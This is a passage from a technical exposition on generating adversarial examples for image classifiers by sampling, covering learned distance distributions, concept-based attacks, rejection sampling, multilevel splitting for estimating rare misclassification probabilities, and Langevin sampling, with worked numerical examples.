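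For this reason they chose the loss by dataset. The MNIST classifier they attacked was adversarially trained and, in their account, had nearly memorised the contours of each digit, so they used the margin loss, which stops adding strokes once the attack succeeds. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, they used cross-entropy because the images are more diverse and the classifier is a weaker generator, so extra confidence does less harm. That reasoning suits the normally trained ResNet-50 they attacked, but adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers can produce realistic pictures, so the shadow problem should return with them.

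### Norms as densities

The simplest distance distributions come from putting a norm into exp(−c1·D). The squared L2 distance gives a Gaussian centred on the original, with variance 1/(2·c1) in every pixel, so a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to c1 = 50. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. The L∞ norm gives what Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an "L∞-spherical" distribution, in which, once the largest change is fixed, every other pixel is equally likely to take any change up to that size.

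The choice of norm affects how the change is spread across the pixels. If the Gaussian and the Laplace distribution both have a standard deviation of 0.1 on an MNIST digit, they produce the same typical L2 distance. But on average, about 2 of the 784 pixels change by more than 0.3 under the Gaussian, and about 11 do under the Laplace.

A Gaussian's density is highest at the original image, which tempts people to think that its samples lie near the original. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that each sample converges near the mean and therefore resembles the original. In high dimensions this is wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.1, each pixel contributes 0.01 to the squared distance on average, and 784 pixels contribute 7.84, so the typical L2 distance is √7.84 = 2.8. About 95% of samples lie between 2.66 and 2.94. The chance of a sample within 1.4 of the original is below 10^−108, even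 though the density at the original is about 10^170 times the density at a typical sample. The number of available images at distance r grows like r^783, which outweighs the higher density near the centre. (The edges of the box make no real difference. A black pixel can only get brighter, but the sizes of its changes follow the same distribution.)

The samples look like the original because faint noise spread over all pixels is easy to ignore, but they are not close to it in L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of only 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, yet random noise of size 2.8 seldom fools a classifier, because little of it points towards a wrong class. Most of the distance in a sample from the product also comes from noise that does not help reach the target. If the classifier's factor moves the centre of the Gaussian by 1.5 towards the target, the typical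 distance from the original rises from 2.8 to about 3.2.

The standard deviation also has to shrink as images grow. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a standard deviation of 0.1 puts samples at a typical distance of 39. To keep them at 2.8, the standard deviation would have to be 0.007.

A Gaussian also treats every direction alike, but people do not. If a handwritten "1" has a stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, moving it two pixels sideways darkens 40 pixels and lights up 40 others, so the squared distance is 80. With c1 = 50, the shifted digit is about 10^1567 times less probable than a typical noisy copy.

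This matters most against a robust classifier, which noise does not fool. When Zhang and colleagues combined a Gaussian p_dis with the margin loss against their adversarially trained MNIST network, the samples had visible overlapping shadows. The 0s lost their roundness, and most of the 1s took on the shape of the target digit.

### Learning a distance from warped copies

As an alternative, they learned p_dis from examples of what should count as close. For MNIST, they built one model per original digit in three steps.

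They first chose transformations that they judged to preserve a digit's meaning, such as shifts, rotations, changes of scale and smooth warps. To make a warp, they placed a 5-by-5 grid of control points on the image, moved each point by a small random amount, and computed the thin-plate spline, the smoothest deformation that moves the old points to the new ones. The warps add variety, because the model overfits when it has too few distinct copies of a single image.

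Next they trained an energy-based model, a network that turns an image into one number E_θ(x), on the transformed copies. The gradient of its training loss is

(average of ∇_θ E_θ over the copies) − (average of ∇_θ E_θ over the model's own samples)

Each training step lowers the energy of the copies and raises the energy of images the model currently generates through Langevin updates. Training settles when the copies and the generated images give the same average gradient.

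Finally, p_dis ∝ exp(−E_θ) replaces the norm. The constant c1 drops out because the network learns its own scale, and the energy of the product is E_θ + c·f. If training went well, a shifted digit now has low energy and a noisy one has high energy, the reverse of their energies under the Gaussian. The classifier's gradient can then slant or bend a digit, whereas before it could only add marks to it.

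Drawing warped copies does not require a trained model, but Langevin sampling needs an energy with a gradient at every image, which the model provides. The model also interpolates, so p_dis gives some density to images that none of the chosen transformations would produce. The list of transformations therefore influences what counts as close without strictly limiting it.

### A diffusion model trained on one photograph

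A short list of warps can't cover all the ways a photograph can vary. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead took a diffusion model already trained on many images and trained it further on the one original. The model still learns to estimate added noise, but now only on noisy copies of this photograph. It gradually stops generating arbitrary pictures and generates variations on this one. Its earlier training determines which variations look natural.

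Here the amount of fine-tuning plays the role that c1 plays for a Gaussian. A network that learned this task perfectly on a single photograph would reproduce that photograph every time, so all the variety in p_dis comes from stopping early. Zhang and colleagues confirm in their 2025 paper on concepts that the length of this training needs careful control to keep the model from collapsing, and they trained for about 20 minutes on single images. The stopping time thus partly defines the distance, and it is harder to state and to compare between studies than a norm limit.

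### From one photograph to a concept

The 2025 paper replaces the photograph with a concept, which can be a particular object, an individual (such as one corgi with a lighter left cheek) or a whole class (such as corgis). A user specifies the concept as a distribution over images of it, either by supplying a generative model or by collecting a set of images and fine-tuning a model on them. An attack on one photograph is the special case where the set contains only that photograph.

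Zhang and colleagues started from DreamBooth, a dataset of 30 animals, dolls and everyday items with five or six photographs each. The photographs of one object often share a background, so they generated more images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, on each object with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. They then showed the photographs to GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, and asked it for prompts that would put the same object in varied settings. The fine-tuned model used these prompts to generate 30 images per object with new poses, viewpoints and surroundings. They left out four objects that either posed problems for generating text or had a cartoon style that needed different fine-tuning settings, and named the remaining 26 sets DreamBoothPlus.

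They then trained a second model on the generated images to learn p_dis. They used an older diffusion model that represents p(x) directly, because Stable Diffusion models images given a prompt, so the prompt's wording would affect the distance. They trained for 8,000 steps per image, which took about eight hours per concept on one H100 GPU. With 30 images, the model did not collapse despite the long training.

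The aim was to widen p_dis so that it reached further into the regions where p_vic is high, and the estimated divergence between the two factors did shrink for every concept. A user may also fix features such as the background and viewpoint and vary only the pose. Zhang and colleagues warn that too little variation leaves too little overlap between the two factors for the attack to work.

The construction derives the distance from the object through several models. About five photographs train one generator, a language model writes its prompts, and the generated pictures train a second generator. If Stable Diffusion changes the shape of an ear in some of its 30 images, a dog with the changed ear also counts as the same dog.

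### Is a sample still a perturbed input?

When closeness is measured by a norm, one can subtract the original from any sample and look at the perturbation, but a concept distribution has no original to subtract. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting image as an adversarial example made "from scratch". *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) excludes such images from its definition of unrestricted adversarial examples, which covers only transformed versions of images that the model classifies correctly. On this view, a classifier that mislabels a newly generated picture of a dog has made an ordinary error, like a mistake on a test set.

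Defenders of the wider usage argue that, mathematically, replacing the norm with a generative model changes only p_dis. Any such density defines a closeness score, −log p_dis(x), and for a Gaussian this score is the squared L2 distance up to a constant. They also argue that, in practice, an attacker may have no original image to preserve. Zhang and colleagues describe a seller who wants to advertise a prohibited item on a platform that filters images automatically. Buyers must recognise the exact item and the filter must miss it, but it doesn't matter which photograph the advertisement came from.

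The practical reply seems better. The score −log p_dis(x) is assigned to a single image and doesn't measure the distance between two images. After fine-tuning, the original photograph may not have the best score. The shared formula therefore doesn't settle whether "perturbed input" is the right name. The seller's case shows that the threat is real whatever it is called.

To separate the effect of an attack from ordinary classifier error, one can draw images from p_dis without the classifier's gradient and count how often the classifier still outputs the target. If that happens once in a thousand draws and guided samples succeed most of the time, guidance accounts for nearly all of the successes. For a broad concept and a similar-looking target, the unguided rate could be much higher, and guidance would then account for less of the attack's success.

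### Who decides the true label?

An adversarial example must be misclassified, so its definition depends on a correct label. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) revised the definition to include the task's oracle, the authority on correct labels, which for images usually means people. Fazlija and colleagues make this precise by requiring that the label most annotators choose be the same for the original and altered images, and that the model's answer differ from it. They separately require that people not rate the altered image as noticeably more modified than real images. In their study, six published attacks failed this imperceptibility condition.

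When the norm limit is small, researchers usually assume that the label is unchanged and don't ask annotators to check. A learned p_dis doesn't justify that assumption. It depends on a choice of transformations that Zhang and colleagues call subjective, and it is easy to choose ones that change the label. Rotation preserves most digits, for example, but half a turn makes a 6 into a 9. The paper's pipeline for digits also ranks the successful samples with a second classifier and keeps those with the highest scores for the original class, so the check on the label depends partly on another network.

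The classifier's factor makes any such mistake worse, because it pulls samples towards the images that should have been excluded. Suppose p_dis for a handwritten 1 puts 0.1% of its probability on images that people read as 7, and 0.001% on images that people read as 1 but the classifier calls 7. Then 99% of the restricted distribution for target 7 consists of genuine sevens, which the classifier labels correctly. A better classifier makes this share larger, because it mistakes fewer 1s for 7s.

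Norms have this difficulty too. When Zhang and colleagues tuned several attacks to just barely fool their robust MNIST classifier, norm-limited PGD significantly changed the meaning of the digits, while their learned p_dis preserved it best. Limiting the norm protects the label only when the changes are small, and small changes do not fool a robust classifier. With the learned distance, critics can at least inspect the example images that encode its assumptions.

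The concept attack has a further problem because its backgrounds vary. Its 30 target classes include coffee mug, pillow, laptop and wardrobe. If a sample shows the corgi beside a mug, "coffee mug" is a defensible label and the classifier has made no mistake. Fazlija and colleagues exclude images with several valid labels because an attacker could otherwise claim success by moving the model from one correct answer to another. Other targets are close to the concepts themselves. Seven of the 26 concepts are dogs and four of the targets are dog breeds. Another concept is a radio-controlled car, and "sports car" is a target.

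Zhang and colleagues note that attacks built for high transfer often draw the target object into the image, and they reject this as a violation of the concept's identity. But their annotators judged whether two pictures show the "same item" and were told to accept added or missing accessories, so a corgi next to a mug passes. Annotators who saw only the sample and could name every class in it would notice the mug.

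## Rejection sampling and the cost of rare targets

The restricted and adversarial distributions both have short formulas, but producing images from them requires a sampling method. Rejection sampling is the simplest method that gives exact samples. It also makes it easy to calculate the work a rare target class requires, measured by the average number of draws per kept sample.

### Von Neumann's method

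John von Neumann, in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1961), a short paper that first appeared in 1951, is the usual source for the method. It needs a target density p̃(x), which may lack its normalising constant, a proposal density q(x) that is easy to sample from, and a number b large enough that p̃(x) ≤ b·q(x) for every x. The sampler then repeats three steps:

1. Draw x from q.
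2. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Keep x if u ≤ p̃(x) / (b·q(x)). Otherwise discard it.

The probability that one attempt lands in a small interval of width dx around x and is accepted is q(x)·dx · p̃(x)/(b·q(x)) = p̃(x)·dx/b. The proposal density q cancels, so the accepted points follow the target density exactly. They are also independent, because every attempt uses fresh random numbers. Samples from a chain of Langevin updates, by contrast, only approach the target density, and successive ones are correlated.

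The acceptance rate, the share of draws the sampler keeps, is Z/b, where Z is the total of p̃. Each kept sample therefore takes b/Z draws on average. If the bound fails in some region, the acceptance probability there would have to exceed 1, and the sampler returns too few points from that region without warning.

For whole images, b is usually enormous unless the proposal is very close to the target. Suppose the target is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of MNIST's 784 pixels and the proposal has standard deviation 1.1. The smallest valid bound is 1.1 per pixel, or 1.1^784 for the image, so each accepted sample takes about 3·10^32 draws.

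### Exact samples in the Gaussian example

In the earlier example, p_dis = N(0, 1) and a draw succeeds if it exceeds 3. The simplest exact sampler for the restricted distribution draws from p_dis and keeps the successes. Here b is 1 and the acceptance rate is P = 0.00135, so each sample takes about 741 draws on average.

A proposal centred on the boundary, N(3, 1), succeeds half the time. Keeping all of its successes costs only 2 draws per sample, but their mean is 3.80 and the restricted distribution has a mean of 3.28. The correction comes from the ratio of the two densities:

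N(0, 1) density / N(3, 1) density = exp(−3x + 4.5) = exp(−4.5) · exp(−3(x − 3))

Beyond 3, the ratio is highest at the boundary, where it equals exp(−4.5). This is the smallest valid bound, and with it von Neumann's rule keeps a success at x with probability exp(−3(x − 3)). A success at 3.1 is kept 74% of the time, and one at 4 only 5%. The samples are again exact, and each takes 8.2 draws on average.

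| Proposal | Rule for successes | Draws per kept sample | Mean of kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | keep all | 741 | 3.28 |
| N(3, 1) | keep all | 2 | 3.80 |
| N(3, 1) | keep with probability exp(−3(x − 3)) | 8.2 | 3.28 |
| N(5, 1) | keep all | 1.02 | 5.06 |
| N(5, 1) | keep with probability exp(−5(x − 3)) | 61 | 3.28 |

These proposals are adversarial distributions p_adv for the loss f(x) = −x, with guidance strengths 0, 3 and 5. The strongest guidance has the highest success rate, but its corrected cost is high because most of its samples lie far beyond the boundary, where the restricted distribution has little mass.

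### Discarding failed samples

Zhang and colleagues (2023) discard failed samples from p_adv and call this rejection sampling. The name is fair, since this is von Neumann's method with p_adv as the proposal and an acceptance probability of 1 for successes and 0 for failures. The procedure corresponds to the "keep all" rule in the table.

To get the restricted distribution from p_adv, one has to keep each success with probability

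exp( −c·(f_max − f(x)) )

where f_max is the highest loss that any success can have. With the margin loss, which Zhang and colleagues used on digits, this probability is always 1 and no correction is needed. Rejection does nothing, however, to repair errors in the Langevin sampler.

With cross-entropy, the correction quickly becomes impractical. The target can win among K classes with a probability barely above 1/K, so f_max is log K. For ten classes and c = 5, a sample with a target probability of 0.99 survives about one time in 95,000. The concept attack on ImageNet used c = 30, and with 1,000 classes the same sample would survive with probability about 10^−90. Even if someone could show that no success near the concept has a target probability below one half, the sample would survive only about one time in 800 million. Filtering strongly guided samples is therefore not a practical way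 to sample from the restricted distribution.

Sampling from p_adv also doesn't by itself reduce the number of draws needed per success. In the Gaussian example with the margin loss and c = 5, we can sample p_adv exactly by drawing x from p_dis and keeping it with probability exp(−5·f(x)), which takes 311 draws per sample. Only 42% of these samples succeed, so each success takes 311/0.42 = 741 draws, the same as before. Reducing this number requires a sampler that follows gradients to move images towards the target, and such samplers are approximate.

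### Ranking the survivors

Discarding failures guarantees that the classifier is fooled. It doesn't guarantee that the image looks good, so the digit pipeline, which Zhang and colleagues set out as their Algorithm 3, goes on selecting:

1. Draw M samples from p_adv.
2. Keep those that the victim classifier assigns to the target class.
3. Sort the rest by the probability that an auxiliary classifier gives to the original class, and keep the top κ percent.
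4. Sort again by the energy of the learned distance distribution, and keep the N samples with the lowest energy.

They note that a person could do the selecting by hand instead. Either way, the output no longer follows p_adv limited to successes.

When M is large, keeping the top κ percent in the third step amounts to requiring a minimum score from the auxiliary classifier, and the samples above that minimum keep their relative weights. But the minimum depends on the batch, so if all the successes for some digit have drifted into the shape of the target, the best κ percent of them still pass. The step also favours images on which the two classifiers disagree, which makes transfer less likely to the auxiliary classifier and probably to others like it.

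The fourth step changes the distribution in a way that depends on M. As M grows with N fixed, the kept samples move towards the most probable image in the surviving region, and in the limit the sampler becomes a point attack by random search. In the Gaussian example, the restricted distribution has a mean of 3.28, while the lowest-energy sample has a mean of 3.03 when chosen from 10 successes and 3.003 when chosen from 100.

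This is much slower in high dimensions. If p_dis is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 on an MNIST digit, a typical sample lies at an L2 distance of 2.80 from the original, and the closest of 100 lies at about 2.62. Ranking by energy then does little more than remove the noisiest samples. A learned energy may vary more between samples than a Gaussian's, in which case the selection has a larger effect.

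### Conservative and aggressive selection

Zhang and colleagues dropped unlimited rejection sampling for the concept attack because p_dis and p_vic may overlap so little that nearly every draw fails. Instead, they use best-of-M selection, drawing M = 10 samples for each concept and target and sorting them by how highly the victim classifier ranks the target class. All successful samples tie for first place, so a second rule breaks the tie. The conservative rule takes the sample with the lowest softmax probability, which they reason has strayed least from the concept. The aggressive rule takes the one with the highest, which they expect to have the most adversarial potential.

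If none of the ten draws succeeds, the procedure still returns an image, namely the failure that came closest by rank. Its output is therefore a mixture of successes and failures, whereas Algorithm 3 returns only successes. (Best-of-M also raises the success rate that a paper reports, simply because each attack gets M tries.)

The tie-break can change the result substantially. If the classifier's confidence rises with x in the Gaussian example, where p_adv = N(5, 1), a single successful sample has a mean of 5.06. From the same ten draws, the conservative choice has a mean of 3.69 and the aggressive choice a mean of 6.54, a difference of almost three standard deviations. The conservative choice is closer to the restricted distribution's mean of 3.28, but more draws move it toward the boundary rather than toward that distribution. With 100 draws its mean is 3.14, which is too close to the boundary.

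Both rules apply only when several samples succeed. When p_dis surrounded a single photograph, Zhang and colleagues found that the rank of the target class determined most choices and the conservative rule had no effect. With a broad concept, many samples succeeded, and the tie-break determined which image they reported.

Ranking the successes is fine for an attacker who wants a good image. But it replaces p_adv with a distribution that depends on M, the ranking score and how often the sampler succeeds, so someone who wants to describe p_adv should pick at random among the successes.

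### No success in N draws

Suppose someone draws N images from p_dis and the classifier never outputs the target. If the true probability of success is P, the chance of this is (1 − P)^N. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −log(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

After N draws without a success, P is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, or below 4.6/N with 99% confidence. After 1,000 failures in the Gaussian example, the 95% bound is 0.003, more than twice the actual value of 0.00135. The bound never reaches zero, and it applies only to the distribution that produced the draws. Failures under p_dis therefore give no bound on what an attacker who follows gradients can find.

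Estimating a rare probability takes more draws than bounding it. With N independent draws, the relative error is about 1/√(N·P), so an error of 10% takes about 100/P draws. That is 74,000 draws in the Gaussian example and 10^14 if P is 10^−12. According to *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023), advanced sampling methods for rare events try to avoid this growth in proportion to 1/P.

### Multilevel splitting

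Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately unlikely ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to classifiers. They needed a score s(x) that says how close an image is to a violation, and for adversarial examples they used the best wrong logit minus the logit of the correct class. This counts any wrong class as a success. For a targeted attack the corresponding score is

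s(x) = z_tar − max over k ≠ tar of z_k

which is at least zero exactly when the target ties or beats every rival. The probability P then splits into a product over rising levels L_1 < L_2 < … < 0:

P = P(s ≥ L_1) · P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1})

The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N images from p_dis and start the estimate at 1.
2. Sort the images by score and set the next level so that a fraction ρ, such as the top 10%, lies above it. If that level would be above zero, use zero.
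3. Multiply the estimate by the fraction of images above the level.
4. If the estimate has fallen below a preset threshold P_min, stop and report zero.
5. Refill the set to N images by copying survivors at random. Then make many small random moves to each copy, using a rule that preserves p_dis and refuses any move that drops below the level.
6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero.

In the Gaussian example with ρ = 10%, the first level lies at x = 1.28 and the second at 2.33. The third would lie at 3.09, so the algorithm uses 3, and 13.5% of the images pass it. The estimate is 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.135 = 0.00135.

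Splitting has no advantage over plain sampling for a probability that large, since each small move calls the classifier. With 1,000 images and 20 moves per image, two refills use about 41,000 calls and give a relative error of 16%. Plain sampling with 41,000 draws gives 13%. At P = 10^−12, the same settings take about 221,000 calls for an error of 33%, if the moves are enough to make the copies independent. Plain sampling would need 9·10^12 calls for the same error.

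Splitting also produces a final set of images that follows p_dis conditioned on success, which is the restricted distribution. For an attack on a norm ball, a researcher can compare these images with those from a guided attack to see how far guidance has shifted the distribution. However, the copies descend from a limited number of survivors, so many will be near-duplicates if they undergo too few moves.

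Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves whether a violation exists, had already shown that 172 of 500 properties can fail. With 10,000 points and 1,000 moves per level, splitting found violations for all 172 and none for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10^10 draws missed the 8 rarest and took about 3 minutes per run, while splitting took about 3 seconds.

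On image classifiers, their results agreed with plain sampling wherever it was feasible. For a network with about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while plain sampling took about an hour. CIFAR-10 images needed more moves per level than MNIST digits for the same accuracy, as expected, since they have about four times as many inputs.

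A report of zero means that P is probably below P_min, but adversarial examples may still exist. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

### Replacing one particle at a time

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, asked the easier question of whether P lies below a critical value p_c. Their "Last Particle" method keeps N images. At each step it removes only the image with the lowest score and replaces it with a moved copy of one of the remaining images. Each removal multiplies the estimate of P by 1 − 1/N.

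The advantage of this procedure is that its error is known. If the replacements are independent, the negative logarithm of the probability above the k-th level is a sum of k exponential random variables divided by N. Tit and colleagues use this to compute a number of steps m after which, if the lowest score is still not positive, they can declare P < p_c with an error probability of at most α. For p_c = 10^−30, α = 1% and N = 2, m is 167. With 40 moves per replacement, this takes about 6,700 classifier calls, whereas plain sampling would need 4.6·10^30 failures in a row to justify the same conclusion. The number of steps grows with log(1/p_c), so squaring p_c roughly doubles it.

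With only two images, however, the method estimates P poorly, even though it works well for the decision. If P is exactly 10^−30, the number of removals is typically about 138, so a typical estimate is 2^−138, or about 10^−42. The estimator is still unbiased, because rare runs with estimates far too high offset the many with estimates too low. With N = 1,000 images, the error falls to roughly 26%, but the method takes 500 times as many steps.

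Tit and colleagues compared their method's decisions with those of a complete formal verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. With p_c = 10^−50, their method certified all 107 cases that the verifier certified and decided 6 that the verifier left unresolved. The method also certified 9 cases that the verifier rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute this to violations rarer than p_c, and ten runs gave the same decisions. The violations may be that rare, or the small moves may have failed to reach them. In either case, an attacker who knew where to look would still have found them.

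They tested uniform noise on 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, with p_c = 10^−15. When each pixel could change by up to 0.02, they certified 81% of the photographs for ResNet-50, using about 1,500 calls per photograph. At 0.06 they certified 59%.

### Adding the gradient

Both methods treat the classifier as a black box and move images blindly. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replaced the hard levels with a smooth family of densities

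π_β(x) ∝ exp(−β·V(x)) · π_0(x), with V(x) = max(−s(x), 0)

Here π_0 is the noise distribution and V is the margin loss, in its untargeted version. This is p_adv with guidance strength β, which approaches the restricted distribution as β grows. Its normalising constant meanwhile falls from 1 to P. (At c = 5 in the Gaussian example the constant is 0.0032. Multiplying it by the 42% success rate gives 0.00135 again.)

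The algorithm raises β in small steps. At each step it weights every image by exp(−Δβ·V), multiplies the running estimate by the average weight, removes low-weight images at random and replaces them with copies of others. It then moves each image with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that gives the image a random push, lets the gradient steer its path, and accepts or rejects the end point. When enough of the images succeed, the algorithm multiplies the estimate by the share of successes and stops.

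For a small MNIST network and uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, P was about 2.7·10^−16. The gradient method needed about 10 moves per step to estimate this, while the method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 and its estimates varied much more. With fewer moves, the older method's estimates were too low by many orders of magnitude. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, where P was about 1.1·10^−8, its estimate was zero even with long runs. These experiments have no independent ground truth. The reference values come from a computationally intensive run of the gradient method itself, though on MNIST the other methods converged to the same value when given enough moves.

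This kind of underestimate is dangerous because a sampler that moves too little makes a classifier look safer than it is. Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased and converges as the number of images grows, but unlike their 2021 method, it has no error guarantee for a finite number of images.

In more recent work on engineering reliability, *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (Eshra and Papakonstantinou, 2025) addresses models without usable gradients. A separate discovery stage looks for several failure regions, and the sampling chains start from what it finds. Splitting has particular trouble finding every region, because if low-scoring images surround a region of successes, the early levels remove the images that might have led there.

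The classifier experiments above used simple noise and counted any wrong class. Changing the score is enough to make them targeted. A learned distance distribution is harder, because splitting must start with exact samples from p_dis and use moves that preserve it. The moves could instead be run on the Gaussian noise that a generator turns into an image. Tit and colleagues already transform Gaussian vectors into uniform noise in a similar way. But with a diffusion model that takes 250 steps per image, the 6,700 classifier calls above would require about 1.7 million generator passes for one original and one target.

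## Langevin sampling on pixels

Langevin sampling follows the gradient of log p_adv, so it can reach a rare target class without having to draw it by chance. But its samples follow p_adv only approximately, and how closely depends on the step size, the amount of noise, the starting image and the length of the run.

### One update, term by term

With step size η and noise scale σ, one update is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − η·c1·∇D(x_ori, x_t) − η·c2·∇f(x_t, y_tar) + σ·z_t )

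Theorem 1, which links this update to p_adv, requires σ² = 2η. For an MNIST digit with the squared L2 distance, c1 = 50, c2 = 5 and η = 0.001, this gives σ ≈ 0.045.

The distance term is −2·η·c1·(x_t − x_ori), which here removes 10% of each pixel's displacement from the original at every step. The classifier term moves the image in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by 0.01 per step if the gradient of f has an L2 length of 2. The noise term moves the whole image by about 1.25, more than a hundred times as far. The classifier term still has an effect because it points in roughly the same direction at every step, while the noise changes direction. Along the gradient, the chain settles at an average displacement of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average displacement of 1.5 would require c2 = 75.

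Finally, Π sets pixels below 0 to 0 and pixels above 1 to 1. On black backgrounds, about half of the noise points out of the box, so with these settings roughly a fifth of the background pixels are exactly 0 at any moment, although the density gives any exact value a probability of zero. A step a hundred times smaller cuts that share to about 2.5%. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 pseudocode for sampling with a learned digit energy starts from Gaussian noise and omits the clipping, so Lamperski's theorem does not cover it as written.

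### Three steps by hand

In the Gaussian example, p_dis = N(0, 1), f(x) = −x, and a sample succeeds if x > 3. With c = 5, η = 0.5 and σ = 1, the distance term is −0.5·x and the classifier term is always +2.5. Suppose the random numbers are 0.4, −0.9 and 1.2.

| Step | Before | Distance term | Classifier term | Noise | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +0.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | −1.45 | +2.5 | −0.9 | 3.05 |
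| 3 | 3.05 | −1.525 | +2.5 | +1.2 | 5.225 |

If the permitted range ended at 5, clipping would move the last position back to 5. Without noise, the positions would be 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375, approaching 5. Over many runs, 88% of chains are above 3 after three steps, compared with 97.7% of exact samples from p_adv.

### Projected gradient descent with random restarts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign of the classifier's gradient and replaces the distance term with a hard limit. It adds no noise after the random starting point. In the Gaussian example with a limit of 4, every run ends at 4, so restarting produces no new points.

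When the energy has several valleys, restarts give different points. Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe PGD with random restarts as sampling from an implicit adversarial distribution. Any random procedure defines a distribution over its outputs, but this one has no stationary density that the attacker could write down beforehand.

Suppose the energy on a line of length 1 has two V-shaped valleys, separated by a ridge at height 0. Valley A is 0.8 wide and 2 deep, and valley B is 0.2 wide and 6 deep. Descent from a uniform random start ends in B 20% of the time, because only the width matters. The density exp(−E) puts 84% of its probability in B. Restarting descent therefore finds the valleys, but the fraction of runs that end in each valley is not its probability under p_adv.

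In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared PGD with sampling from a p_adv that combined a Gaussian p_dis with the margin loss. They attacked an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and tuned both methods until people still recognised the original digit in about 90% of the images. Of 1,800 targeted examples per method, 25.3% succeeded with PGD and 30.2% with sampling. On a normally trained network of the same design, the rates were 15.1% and 17.4%. The methods also treat distance differently, so the noise alone may not explain these gaps.

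Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, had already used Langevin updates to sample from a density proportional to exp(loss − (γ/2)·squared distance), which is an untargeted version of p_adv. They used the samples for training, but also tried a version that limits the change to each pixel as an attack on their own CIFAR-10 classifier. With a limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.23% under 20 steps of PGD and to 59.69% under 20 Langevin steps. With a limit of 12/255, it fell to 39.37% and 47.53% respectively. They called the two attacks similar in strength, which is fair at small limits but not at 12/255.

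### When the chain converges

Lamperski's theorem requires a bounded convex set, a gradient that changes at a limited rate, a start inside the set and a step size η of at most 1/2. In practice, the squared L2 distance term also requires η to stay below 1/c1. Otherwise, the term pushes the image past the original to a point farther away than where it started.

Even after infinitely many steps, the chain doesn't follow p_adv exactly because its step size is finite. *Local and Global Contraction Principles for MCMC Mixing* (2026) calls the chain's stationary distribution the "biased" target, which approaches the intended density as the step size shrinks. In the MNIST setting above, without the classifier and the clipping, the variance of each pixel is 5% too large. The typical distance from the original is then 2.87 instead of 2.80, which is within the normal spread for a digit.

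The same 5% matters more in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The typical distance is 2.6% too large, but distances under the true density have a standard deviation of only about 0.18%. The chain's output is therefore about 14 standard deviations from a typical sample, although no single pixel looks wrong.

A Metropolis step removes this bias. It compares the density before and after each move and randomly rejects some of the moves that lower the density, with a correction for how likely the reverse move is. *High-accuracy sampling from constrained spaces with the Metropolis-adjusted Preconditioned Langevin Algorithm* (Srinivasan, Wibisono and Wilson, 2024) develops such a method for convex sets. Its bound on the number of steps grows only with a power of the logarithm of the required accuracy. The bound depends on conditions on the energy that a neural network's loss may not meet,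 and rejecting moves does not help a chain cross from one region to another.

### Separate regions and the starting point

A chain crosses the ridge between two valleys only when the noise carries it uphill for long enough, and the waiting time grows roughly exponentially with the height of the climb. In the two-valley example, a chain must climb 2 to leave A and 6 to leave B, which multiplies the waiting time by about 7 and 400. For a climb of 50 the factor is 5·10^21. If chains start uniformly and stop before many have crossed, the share in B is therefore still close to the 20% that PGD restarts would give.

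The constants in Lamperski's theorem don't grow exponentially only if D²·ℓ/T is below 8, where D is the diameter of the set, ℓ limits how fast the gradient changes, and T is the temperature, which is 1 when σ² = 2η. For MNIST, D² is 784, so even with no classifier, the weight c1 on the squared L2 distance would have to be below 0.0051. The Gaussian would then have a standard deviation of about 10 per pixel, ten times the pixel range, and its samples would look like random noise.

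Song and Ermon's *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* also lists slow mixing as a problem with Langevin sampling, along with poor score estimates where data is scarce. Their remedy was a network that estimates scores at several noise levels. At high noise the valleys merge, so a chain can move between them before the noise is reduced.

In Langevin sampling on pixels, the starting point can determine what the samples look like. Jagatap and colleagues start near the original image, whereas Zhang and colleagues start from random noise. In one MNIST experiment, Jagatap and colleagues used γ = 0.05 and 40 steps of size 0.25. With these settings, the distance term leaves about 60% of the initial random displacement, so much of the variety among the samples comes from the starting points.

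Starting chains from the original image, from static and from a real image of the target class helps check whether the runs are long enough. If the three groups of samples differ, the runs are too short. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are long enough, because all three groups may have missed the same region.

### Effective temperature

Many implementations set the noise separately from the step size. At temperature T, a Langevin chain for the density exp(−E/T) needs noise with variance 2ηT. A chain with step η and noise scale σ therefore samples, for small steps, at the effective temperature

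T = σ² / (2η)

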